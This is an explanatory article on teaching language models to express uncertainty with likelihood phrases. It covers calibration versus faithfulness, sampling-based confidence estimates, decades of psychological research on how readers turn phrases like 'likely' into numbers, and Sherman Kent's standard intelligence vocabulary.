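# Teaching language models to express uncertainty in words that readers interpret correctly

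## From a model's confidence to a reader's belief

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in writing. People ask these programs many questions whose answers are uncertain, such as whether a treatment will work, whether a news story is accurate, or who directed an obscure film. If an answer expresses that uncertainty at all, it usually does so with a likelihood phrase, which is a word or phrase, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", that states how probable something is without giving a number. Doctors, intelligence analysts and climate scientists used likelihood phrases long before chatbots did, and psychologists have been measuring how people interpret them for more than half a century.

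A phrase that expresses uncertainty works only if the reader takes it to mean roughly the probability that the evidence supports. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that even a perfectly accurate prediction can mislead when the model and its readers attach different meanings to the words.

### Four steps and where they fail

A model's internal confidence in a claim is the probability that its behaviour implies. The model picks a phrase, and the reader infers a probability from that phrase, which is the answer's expressed confidence. The reader then relies on the claim, checks it or drops it, depending on the inferred probability.

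Suppose a model makes 100 claims, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and 70 of them are true. If the model calls each claim "very likely" and readers take that to mean about 85%, they will expect about 15 false claims and get 30. The readers are overconfident by about 15 points, even though the model's internal confidence was accurate. A reader who checks any claim below 80% would check none of these, but would have checked all 100 if told 70%.

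Someone who sees only the phrases and the results cannot tell where the 15 points crept in. Three different faults would produce the same gap:

- The internal confidence may be wrong. If the model's internal confidence had been 85% with only 70 claims true, "very likely" would have passed that confidence on correctly, and the fault would lie in the confidence itself.
- The phrase may not match the confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, prepared training data with a table in which 70% earns "likely" and "very likely" begins above 80%. A model trained on that table that still writes "very likely" at 70% has picked the wrong phrase.
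- The reader may take the phrase differently. If the developer's table had put "very likely" at 70%, the model would have followed it exactly and readers would still have understood 85%.

Researchers can tell the second fault from the third only if someone has defined what the phrase should mean. Nobody has done this for a chatbot that learned its phrasing from ordinary text, so they can measure only the total mismatch between the chatbot's internal confidence and what readers infer. Faults can also cancel out. If a model's internal confidence is 85%, but it is right 70% of the time and writes a phrase readers take as 70%, readers get the correct number by accident.

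Readers can also differ over what a stated confidence level measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users in March 2025 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence given as a label, a percentage or a turn of phrase. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked. Several switched between readings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but the interviews show that replacing words with numbers would not by itself settle what readers infer.

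The same interviews are relevant to the fourth step. One participant would use the stated confidence to decide how much research to do, and the group considered a confident wrong answer far worse than a hesitant right one. The effect on trust may be slight, though. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that displaying confidence or sources slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

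### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, write this as Pr(answer correct | p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where p is the stated probability. Faithfulness means that expressed confidence matches internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined it for single answers, so that a model scores lower both for hedging a claim it is sure of and for flatly stating one it is unsure of.

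A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a second model also gets 70 of 100 claims right. It has 90% internal confidence in 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% internal confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are true. If its wording conveys 70% every time, the model is calibrated but misstates its own confidence by 20 points on every claim. The reader learns how accurate the model is on average, but not which claims to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in every answer.

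For the reverse case, Yona and colleagues (2024) imagine a model trained on text from conspiracy channels. As an illustration, if the model has an internal confidence of 95% in each claim and its wording conveys 95%, but only 40 in 100 of its claims are true, then its wording reports its internal state perfectly but leaves readers badly misinformed.

| Model | Internal confidence | Expressed confidence | True claims per 100 | Calibrated | Faithful |
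|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 70% | 85% | 70 | No | No |
| Uniform hedging | 90% on half, 50% on half | 70% | 70 | Yes | No |
| Trained on conspiracy text | 95% | 95% | 40 | No | Yes |

Researchers disagree over which property to aim for. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness because it is attainable. For stated confidence to be both calibrated and useful for each claim, a model must separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and they doubt that models can do this well enough. Faithfulness depends instead on the model's own confidence, which can in principle always be computed from the model. A faithful model can still make false claims with high internal confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

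Someone asking about a medicine wants to know whether a claim is true and has little interest in whether the model would repeat it. Wording that faithfully conveys the model's internal confidence helps that reader only as far as the confidence tracks the truth. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting anything about itself. Much therefore depends on how researchers measure internal confidence and how well it tracks the truth.

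### Estimating internal confidence by repeated sampling

The usual method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers conflict with the claim at issue. Yona and colleagues drew 20 extra answers per question in 2024 and had a second model judge each for contradiction. With k extra answers,

confidence in a claim = 1 − (number of answers that contradict it ÷ k).

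If the claim is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, "August 4, 1961" counts as agreement and "1962" as a contradiction. The method counts contradictions rather than requiring identical meaning, so that a model that says "Honolulu" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half is not scored as uncertain. On 100 examples, the judge's scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes a close variant, in which a sampled answer that neither supports nor contradicts the claim counts as half inconsistent.

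Eikema and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of who pushed Big Bird, the *Sesame Street* character. The sampled answers divide among Elmo, Grover and Oscar. Elmo's share would justify "possible", but the answers that name him are worded as certain. The share depends on the sampling settings, and settings that favour the model's top answer make the model look more certain than it is. Eikema and colleagues therefore sampled from the model's unaltered distribution.

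The method measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can repeat a mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. They then tested a detector that flags an answer as doubtful when the samples differ in meaning, scoring it on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers and 0.5 is chance. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the detector scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they did not. Larger models in the same families made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

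Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which members of a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Had GPT-4.1 called all those answers "very likely", the wording would have been broadly faithful to the agreement among its samples, but about half the answers would have been wrong. The course members wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model version, but Ding found the same pattern when rerunning 48 questions with a fixed version.

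GPT-4.1 does not write out long reasoning before it answers. Newer models often do, and that might have helped. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off with everything else unchanged. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but in all ten comparisons it raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, that chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 with the smaller of two model sizes. So a reasoning model makes fewer errors, but when it is wrong, its samples are less likely to reveal the error by disagreeing. A small audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) supports this finding. All three additional samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of nine errors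 by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet.

Agreement is still useful because it rose with correctness in all twelve conditions that Ding examined, though weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Low agreement is a fair reason to hedge, but high agreement is a much weaker reason to sound certain. Asking a different model can help. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated an error. However, different models can still share errors, and Ding found that GPT and some Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

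### What the probability is about

"Rain is unlikely" gives the probability of an event, while "I think it was Elmo" gives the speaker's confidence in a claim that is already true or false. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found, in two years of *New York Times* articles and in experiments, that English speakers tend to use "sure" and "confident" for gaps in their knowledge and "chance" and "likely" for matters they see as random. For example, "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds more natural than "there is a 75% chance that the Amazon is longer than the Nile." Listeners took talk of chances as a sign that the speaker had frequencies in mind. A model that writes "it is very likely that Elmo did it" may therefore lead readers to think it is relying on frequencies when it is not.

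The distinction also matters for measurement, because agreement between samples estimates the model's confidence in its claim, not the probability of the event. When asked for the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, a model may answer "one in six" in every sample. Agreement is then 100% and the model's confidence in its claim is complete, but the probability of rolling a six is still about 17%.

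Calling an outcome "likely" doesn't show how much evidence supports the estimate. If one drug helped 7 of 10 patients in a trial and another helped 7,000 of 10,000, the best estimate of the next patient's chances may be 70% for both, and "likely" fits both. But a single new trial could easily change the first estimate and would barely change the second.

Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the right answer may be unclear even if the model can recall every release date. Yona and colleagues suggest that the model should then state its assumption ("if you mean the global premiere"), and use "I'm not sure, but I think" when the uncertainty comes from a gap in its knowledge.

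### Why use words at all

A model could avoid some of these troubles by printing a percentage after every claim. One argument for using words instead is that they are more natural. Juanchich and Sirota review figures in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* showing that English-speaking children learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "percent" at about eight. Words also convey information that a number alone does not, such as the speaker's attitude to the outcome or, as in the Harry Potter case, the source of the doubt.

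The other argument is that words convey vagueness, which is honest when the uncertainty is vague. Juanchich and Sirota asked people aloud about quiz facts, other people's choices, and dice and cards. Participants answered in words 83% of the time when the doubt came from missing knowledge, and 36% of the time for dice and cards. When a later experiment used pie charts to make every probability equally precise, these rates were 42% and 41%. Much of the apparent preference for words therefore seems to be reluctance to give a precise number when the uncertainty is vague.

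The preference for words is mostly the speaker's. In a 1993 study by Wallsten and colleagues, cited by Juanchich and Sirota, 45% of people said they usually preferred words for giving their own opinions, while 70% preferred to receive numbers from others. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, also report that senders favour words, but add that words don't allow fine distinctions and remain imprecise even when they are assigned numerical ranges.

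## How readers turn likelihood phrases into numbers

Readers seldom put a number on "likely" unless someone asks them to. To get one, psychologists ask readers for a single best estimate, for a lowest, best and highest value, or for ratings of how well many probabilities fit the phrase.

### Measuring one person's reading

A single number is the quickest kind of answer to collect. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, showed people one phrase at a time and asked for their best estimate, from 0 to 100, of the probability an expert would mean by it. People favour round numbers. In the survey *Perception of Probability Words*, 1,795 of 2,091 responses (86%) ended in 0 or 5, so one person's number is accurate to about five points at best.

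A best estimate also doesn't show how vague the phrase is to the person who gives it, but asking for the lowest and highest probabilities the phrase could stand for does. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and other colleagues in which the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". Hamm (1991) asked 65 people for ranges on 19 phrases, and the typical range was a single value only for "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

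Someone whose range for "likely" is 55% to 90% may think 70% fits the word much better than 56%, but the range doesn't show this. The preference can be recorded with a membership function, a curve showing how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). To draw one, experimenters show a person pairs of spinners (wheels divided into sectors) and ask which wheel's probability fits the phrase better and by how much, or they have the person rate one wheel at a time. The curve is not a probability distribution, so the area under it need not equal 1, and several probabilities can fit a phrase fully.

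Drawing the full curve takes many judgments, but three numbers are enough for a rough version. Suppose a reader says that "likely" means at least 55%, ideally 70% and at most 90%. If the fit rises in a straight line from the lowest number to the best, and falls in a straight line from there to the highest, the curve is a triangle. Writing p for the probability and m(p) for its fit:

m(p) = (p − 0.55) ÷ 0.15 for p from 0.55 to 0.70

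m(p) = (0.90 − p) ÷ 0.20 for p from 0.70 to 0.90

m(p) = 0 for every other p

A probability of 60% then fits "likely" to degree 0.33, 80% fits to degree 0.5, and 50% doesn't fit at all.

To sum the curve up in one number, researchers often average all the probabilities, weighting each by its fit:

centre = ∫ p · m(p) dp ÷ ∫ m(p) dp

For a triangle this is the mean of the three numbers, here about 72%. It is slightly above the reader's best number because the reader's range extends further above 70% than below it. If the same reader gives 70%, 85% and 95% for "very likely", the two triangles cross near 79%, and above that point "very likely" fits better than "likely". Crossings like this are one way to set the ranges of a standard scale, an official list that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

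Some real curves rise or fall steadily instead of peaking in the middle. In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak and 25% fell steadily as the probability rose. For "very good chance", 44% had a peak and another 44% kept rising towards certainty. Some people evidently take "very good chance" to mean a particular region of the scale, while others take it to mean "this high or higher", a difference that is lost if each person gives only a single best number.

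Membership functions also predict behaviour that the experimenters did not use to draw them. In one test, people saw two probabilities, in words or figures, and picked the larger as fast as they could. A model that used membership functions predicted their response times 70% better than a similar model without them. The method used to measure what phrases mean seems to matter little for the overall picture. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people for single numbers, acceptable ranges, and phrases that suited a given number, and the results agreed closely.

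A reader who has to act on a phrase needs one number rather than a curve. Wallsten and Budescu propose that the reader ignores probabilities whose fit falls below a threshold, then picks one of the rest at random, with better fits more likely to be picked. With a threshold of 0.5, the reader in the example would consider only probabilities from 62.5% to 80%. That reader might act on 65% one day and 75% the next, and would average about 71% over many choices. Repeated choices between lotteries support the idea, but Wallsten and Budescu say it needs more testing.

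### Averages for common phrases

In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected the probabilities that 188 people assigned to 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%. Beyth-Marom (1982) worked with political forecasters and sorted 19 phrases into seven probability ranges. The middle half of the forecasters' readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, and Lichtenstein and Newman's average for the word was 72%.

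Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated the average numerical values given to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly across studies, even though the instructions, question formats and contexts differed. Mosteller and Youtz took this as a sign that a code of phrases with agreed meanings might be workable.

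*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, with about 2,200 participants. Average estimates for the 35 phrases measured in at least four studies ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", so people leave room for exceptions even with words that logically allow none. Mosteller and Youtz (2006) also note in *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* that people call things "certain" when they happen less than 100% of the time.

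Vogel and colleagues found that estimates for 29 of the 35 phrases differed between studies by more than chance would explain. A difference of a few points can be statistically clear and still be small enough to allow an official code, so this finding is compatible with Mosteller and Youtz. But the samples were narrow. Eleven of the 21 studies used students, ten came from the United States, and only one asked patients, although doctors often use these phrases with patients.

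A larger list comes from Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, who pooled the work of Lichtenstein and Newman, Beyth-Marom, and Vogel and colleagues with a British study of confidence phrases to get values for 115 expressions. These are their values for nine common phrases:

| Phrase | Pooled average | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 782 |
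| Very likely | 85% | 1,079 |
| Probable | 68% | 2,311 |
| Likely | 66% | 2,227 |
| Possible | 46% | 2,663 |
| Uncertain | 36% | 1,402 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 1,752 |
| Very unlikely | 12% | 1,304 |
| Almost impossible | 8% | 559 |

These figures are rough. Vogel and colleagues had already included Lichtenstein and Newman's data, so the pool counts some of those 188 people twice. The pool also has "reasonably possible" at 50% and "impossible" at 0%, while Vogel and colleagues have them at 62% and 7%. A ten-point gap between two phrases in the table probably reflects a real difference in meaning, but the two-point gap between "probable" and "likely" does not. Reagan and colleagues found that phrases built on those two words were interchangeable.

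None of the 35 phrases in the meta-analysis averages between 50% ("perhaps") and 62% ("reasonably possible"), so a writer who is 55% sure has no everyday word for it. The longer list includes "slight odds in favor" at 55% and "better than even" at 58%, but these are almost numbers themselves.

People agree more on the order of likelihood phrases than on their numerical values. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of 23 phrases in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked the phrases similarly but gave them considerably different numbers. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, found that individuals used very different sets of phrases, but that phrases with the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. For example, if one person's third-strongest phrase is "probable" and another's is "a good chance", they probably mean about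 the same thing. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which phrases label the points on a scale that people otherwise share.

Individual readers are less reliable than groups even at putting likelihood phrases in the intended order. Harris and colleagues asked 110 British students to assign numbers to the seven phrases used in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The phrases run from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Only 37% of the students gave numbers that strictly followed the intended order.

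### Disagreement between readers

The average reading of "likely" is 66%, but that is a poor guide to how any one reader will interpret it. In Reagan and colleagues' experiment, individual readings ranged from 50% to 95%. Readers agree more closely on phrases for the midpoint. In *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of responses to "about even" were all exactly 50%.

People also differ in the phrases they choose. When Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) showed 20 people wheels with 11 different probabilities and let them describe the chances freely, the group produced 111 different phrases. Writers can't easily learn from experience that readers interpret a phrase differently, because readers rarely report the number they inferred. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average,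 the ranges contained less than 65%.

Budescu and Wallsten (1985) tested whether individuals interpret likelihood phrases consistently, using 32 psychology students. Vogel and colleagues cite the result as evidence that each person's understanding of a phrase is stable, even though it differs from other people's. Membership functions support this, because they rest on judgments that change little when experimenters repeat the questions. In the 1988 experiment, though, people who described the same wheels on several occasions applied each phrase to a range of probabilities. In about half the cases, the variation within one person was larger than the variation between people. The two findings are compatible if a phrase has a stable but wide range of meanings for each person. For example, someone might consistently accept that "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 90%, but use it for a 60%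 wheel one day and an 80% wheel the next.

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" as the exception among their 52 expressions because it "had distinctly different meanings for different people". The word literally means only that something can happen, which is true at 1% and at 99%. Some readers probably take it to mean "it can't be ruled out" and give a low number, while others take it to mean "it could go either way" and give a number near 50%. If half of a group read "possible" as 20% and half as 60%, the average of 40% would not match any reader's interpretation.

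"Possible" is the most studied phrase in Vogel and colleagues' review, but even with 22 sets of results, its average remains a poor guide to what a reader will think it means. Adding a qualifier helps more than collecting more data. "Barely possible" comes out at 13% in the pooled list, and the meta-analysis's studies of "reasonably possible" differ no more than chance would explain.

Although readers disagree about what likelihood phrases mean, people in laboratory gambles do almost as well with words as with numbers on average. In the 1988 experiment, people who bid on lotteries won only 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less when they saw numerical probabilities instead of their own phrases. Two years later, Budescu and Wallsten had one person describe the odds to another, who then placed the bids. Average bids were the same for words and numbers. The errors seem to cancel out because some readers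 take a phrase too high and others too low. This doesn't help an individual reader who misjudges a phrase, and decisions did vary more when people used words.

Stating probabilities in words also changed what people paid attention to. When González-Vallejo and colleagues (1994) asked people to rank gambles, the rankings followed prize size when the probabilities were given in words, and followed the probabilities when these were given as numbers. Wallsten and Budescu explain this as a general tendency to give less weight to vaguer information.

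### From the writer's side to the reader's

Readers tend to interpret a likelihood phrase as closer to 50% than the writer meant. Two experiments reviewed by Wallsten and Budescu found this difference, and one also found that membership functions were wider for phrases that someone else had chosen. A forecaster who writes "very likely" to mean 90% may therefore be understood to mean 80%, even if the reader would also use the phrase for 90%. Tests of the IPCC's phrases on the public also found that readers' numbers were closer to 50% than intended.

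In studies by Beyth-Marom and by Brun and Teigen (1988), people disagreed more about most phrases when the phrases described a specific event than when they stood alone. Half the studies in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis gave people no specific event, so its averages probably understate the disagreement in real use. Hamm's experiment also suggests that readers disagree more in real use. People agreed more when they saw the 19 phrases in order of strength than when they saw them shuffled, and readers of ordinary text never see the ordered list.

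### Base rates

An event's base rate, or how often such events happen in general, can greatly change the number readers assign to a likelihood phrase. Wallsten's 1986 experiment tested professional weather forecasters on phrases used outside their field. The US National Weather Service lets forecasters write "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain, so they already had a fixed meaning for the word. They read "chance" as 39% on average when it described the likelihood that a footballer's twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken, which is common, and as 18% when it described life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare.

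People with professional training in the word's official meaning therefore gave it a number 21 points lower for one event than for the other, a drop of more than half. The two events also differ in severity, but the next experiments suggest that severity, if it had any effect, should have raised the flu-shot reading. Ordinary readers adjust in the same way, taking "probable" to mean a higher number for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October.

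A reader is right to adjust for the base rate if the writer has not. If "chance" means only "I have seen some sign of this", a reader should assign a lower probability to a rare event than to a common one. But a writer who calls a rare disease "likely" has normally already accounted for its rarity. A reader who adjusts again counts the rarity twice, and will underestimate the risk when a warning is unexpected.

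The number of possible outcomes also affects how people interpret likelihood phrases. Tsao and Wallsten (1994) found that people's membership functions, especially for low and middling phrases, depended on whether an event was one of two outcomes or one of four. Participants also estimated how often an event would happen in 100 tries. They did equally well with words and numbers when there were two outcomes, but worse with words than with numbers when there were four. For example, "an even chance" of winning means 50% in a two-person race, but would mean 10% in a raffle where ten people hold one ticket each.

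### Severity and prior beliefs

Weber and Hilton (1990) put likelihood phrases into medical scenarios and found that people gave a phrase a higher number when the outcome it described was more serious. This may be because readers allow for tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) argue that a doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when "probably" would be closer to the doctor's opinion, and that a patient who expects this will adjust the number upwards.

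The evidence on severity is weaker than that on base rates. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and Weber and Hilton acknowledged that this made the two effects hard to separate. When Sutherland and colleagues (1991) described side effects of a blood transfusion to 100 cancer patients, they understood the phrases in much the same way whether the side effect was illness or death. Good outcomes can also raise readings. Mullet and Rivet (1991) tested 24 French expressions in predictions about schoolchildren, and people gave higher numbers when the prediction was about passing a test than about failing one. Severity alone doesn't explain that result. Together, these findings suggest that what is at stake can change a reading, but not always in the same direction.

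Readers' opinions may also affect the number they assign to a phrase. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, asked members of the American public what probabilities the phrases in IPCC statements conveyed. The answers varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. People who believed more strongly in climate change tended to read higher probabilities into statements that it would happen. A wide membership function allows this, because a reader can take "likely" to mean either 60% or 80% without misreading it.

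The effect doesn't always appear. When 196 American online workers and 198 British students read climate predictions with phrases for low and middling probabilities, neither their climate beliefs nor their environmental attitudes predicted the numbers they gave. These readers could open a table of the official meanings with one click, which may have reduced the influence of their opinions. The earlier work also concentrated on phrases for higher probabilities. Budescu, Por and Broomell measured beliefs without changing them, so they found an association, which doesn't show that a person who changed their mind about the climate would read the phrases differently.

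### Translation

Harris and colleagues gave the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases to 110 students in London and, in the panel's own Chinese translation, to 84 students in Shandong province. Both groups were first-year psychology students, with nearly the same proportion of men and women. The Chinese translation rendered "unlikely" with a term that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of exactly zero. The researchers replaced it with a better translation for the main comparison.

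The Chinese students typically read "likely" as 50%, "very likely" as 70% and "virtually certain" as 86.5%. Excluding the phrase for even odds, their answers were on average 20 points from the midpoint of the scale, compared with 32 points for the British students. They also disagreed more with one another. For a typical phrase, the middle half of their answers spanned 26 points, compared with 13 for the British students. Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in strict order.

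The students might have differed in ways unrelated to language, so the researchers repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park in London and 105 in a park in Jinan, the capital of Shandong. The typical Chinese reading was again 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". But this time the British answers were closer to the middle for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". One British participant, thinking aloud, said she would choose a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

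Country explained a modest share of the variation, about 6% among the students and 12% in the parks once other effects were set aside. The difference can still be large for a particular phrase. A Chinese reader may take the word for "likely" to mean that the odds are even. Because everyone in China read Chinese and everyone in London read English, the experiments can't show whether the cause lies in the chosen words or in how Chinese speakers talk about chance generally. Either way, translating a phrase with its dictionary equivalent does not necessarily preserve the probability it conveys.

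### Positive and negative phrases

A reader can assign the same number to two likelihood phrases and still get different impressions from them. "There is a small chance that the treatment will work" draws attention to the treatment working, while "it is unlikely that the treatment will work" draws attention to its failing. Psychologists call this property directionality. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" are positive phrases, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" are negative.

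A phrase's direction is separate from the probability it conveys, since "not certain" is negative but may describe something quite probable. Direction is also separate from whether the outcome is good or bad. "A risk of infection" is a positive phrase because it draws attention to the infection happening. One test of direction is to ask people to finish a sentence with a reason. Most people finish "it is uncertain that she will win, because" by mentioning her opponent's skill, and "she has a chance of winning, because" by mentioning her own.

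For low probabilities, positive and negative phrases differ only in how strongly they point away from the event. In one experiment, 100 American online workers judged how well different reasons fit predictions about whether a student called Anna would pass a test. "It is unlikely that Anna will pass" fit much better with a reason for failing, such as missed classes, than with a reason for passing. "There is a small likelihood that Anna will pass" also fit better with a reason for failing, but by less, as "small" counteracts the positive noun "likelihood". For middling probabilities, positive phrases pointed clearly towards the event, while the IPCC's "about as likely as not" was neutral.

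A phrase's direction can hint at what to do, and so change decisions even when it doesn't change the number readers assign. Teigen and Brun (1999) told people about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" that it would help advised her to try it, compared with a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People put both phrases at about 30–35%. Of those who instead saw a numerical probability, which gave no such hint, 58% recommended the treatment.

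Acting on that hint can lead readers to take unnecessary precautions or to skip necessary ones. In a role-playing game, 55 university students read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate an area. They gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide, lost 50 for staying when one came, and lost 5 for evacuating unnecessarily. Landslides had seemed equally probable to them under positive and negative forecasts beforehand, but they evacuated more often after positive ones.

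| Result over all decisions | Positive phrases | Negative phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide came and nobody had evacuated | 6% | 11% |
| Evacuated and no landslide came | 31% | 17% |

Positive phrases led to more wrong decisions in total but higher scores, because a missed landslide lowered the score so much. If a missed landslide had lowered the score less, or an evacuation had lowered it more, the negative phrases could have led to higher scores. The students found the negative phrases more useful for deciding, but they blamed the forecaster more when a negative forecast had led people to stay and a landslide followed.

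Readers also place negative phrases further from 50% than the positive phrases they seem to mirror. Lichtenstein and Newman found 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", rather than the 21% that an exact opposite would get. Reagan and colleagues report the same pattern for most pairs, but not for phrases built on "chance". In the pooled list, "likely" is 16 points above 50% and "unlikely" is 30 points below it.

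Rewording a claim as a denial of its opposite can change the probability that readers infer. Suppose a language model is 70% sure of a claim. If it writes that the claim is "likely to be true", the pooled averages suggest that readers will infer a 66% probability. If it writes "unlikely to be false", the averages suggest that readers will infer a 20% probability of error, which leaves an 80% probability that the claim is true. A developer who treats the two wordings as equivalent will misjudge how readers interpret at least one of them.

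### Two phrases together

Answers often contain more than one likelihood phrase, as in "it is possible, and I think likely, that the film came out in 1998". One way to combine them, taken from logic, is to require that both apply. A probability then fits the pair only as well as it fits the phrase it suits less, so a probability that fits "likely" well but "possible" poorly is a poor fit for the pair.

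In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu describe, people judged likelihood phrases singly and in combination, and the results ruled out every rule of this kind. The combined judgments looked like averages of the separate ones, though different people averaged in different ways. Duan and colleagues use this finding to score the wording of a language model's answer. With their values, an answer that contains "possible" (46%) and "very likely" (85%) gets a confidence of 66%, the same as a plain "likely".

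The experiments don't show that readers average two phrases from a single writer. They tested how people combine separate pieces of advice, such as the opinions of two forecasters, whereas a single writer may be using the second phrase to correct or refine the first. People don't always average separate advice either. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021) found that when two financial analysts both call a gain "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely", which is stronger than either forecast. Agreement between two sources is a good reason to be more confident, but the same writer repeating "likely" in two sentences is not, and a scoring method based only on the phrases would treat both cases the same.

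## Standard phrases in intelligence reports

An organisation whose readers disagree about what "likely" means can publish a standard scale and tell its writers to follow it. American intelligence officials tried this in the 1950s, after a warning about Yugoslavia turned out to mean different things even to the people who had approved it.

### Sherman Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union or its satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was then a member of the Board of National Estimates, the group in charge of such reports. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent put them at 65/35 in favour of an attack.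 This surprised the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had agreed on any of them. The members' answers may have differed because they attached different numbers to the phrase, even though they agreed about the danger, or because they disagreed about the danger and each found the phrase vague enough to accept. Either way, the wording hid the disagreement from the people best placed to resolve it. No invasion came, but this didn't show whose number was right. That outcome is likely when the chance of invasion is 20%, and it still happens one time in five when the chance is 80%.

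### Kent's chart and its opponents

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave this up. The evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers could not have recovered them from the words anyway. For their second attempt they started from the numbers and kept only five levels. Kent gave each level a central value and a margin, which work out as these ranges:

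| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The chart has no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent also saw a problem with 30%, which is high for an event like an invasion. An analyst who follows the chart and calls the invasion "improbable" will sound more dismissive than the number warrants, and will need extra words to avoid this. Psychologists later studied the same problem as the directionality of negative phrases.

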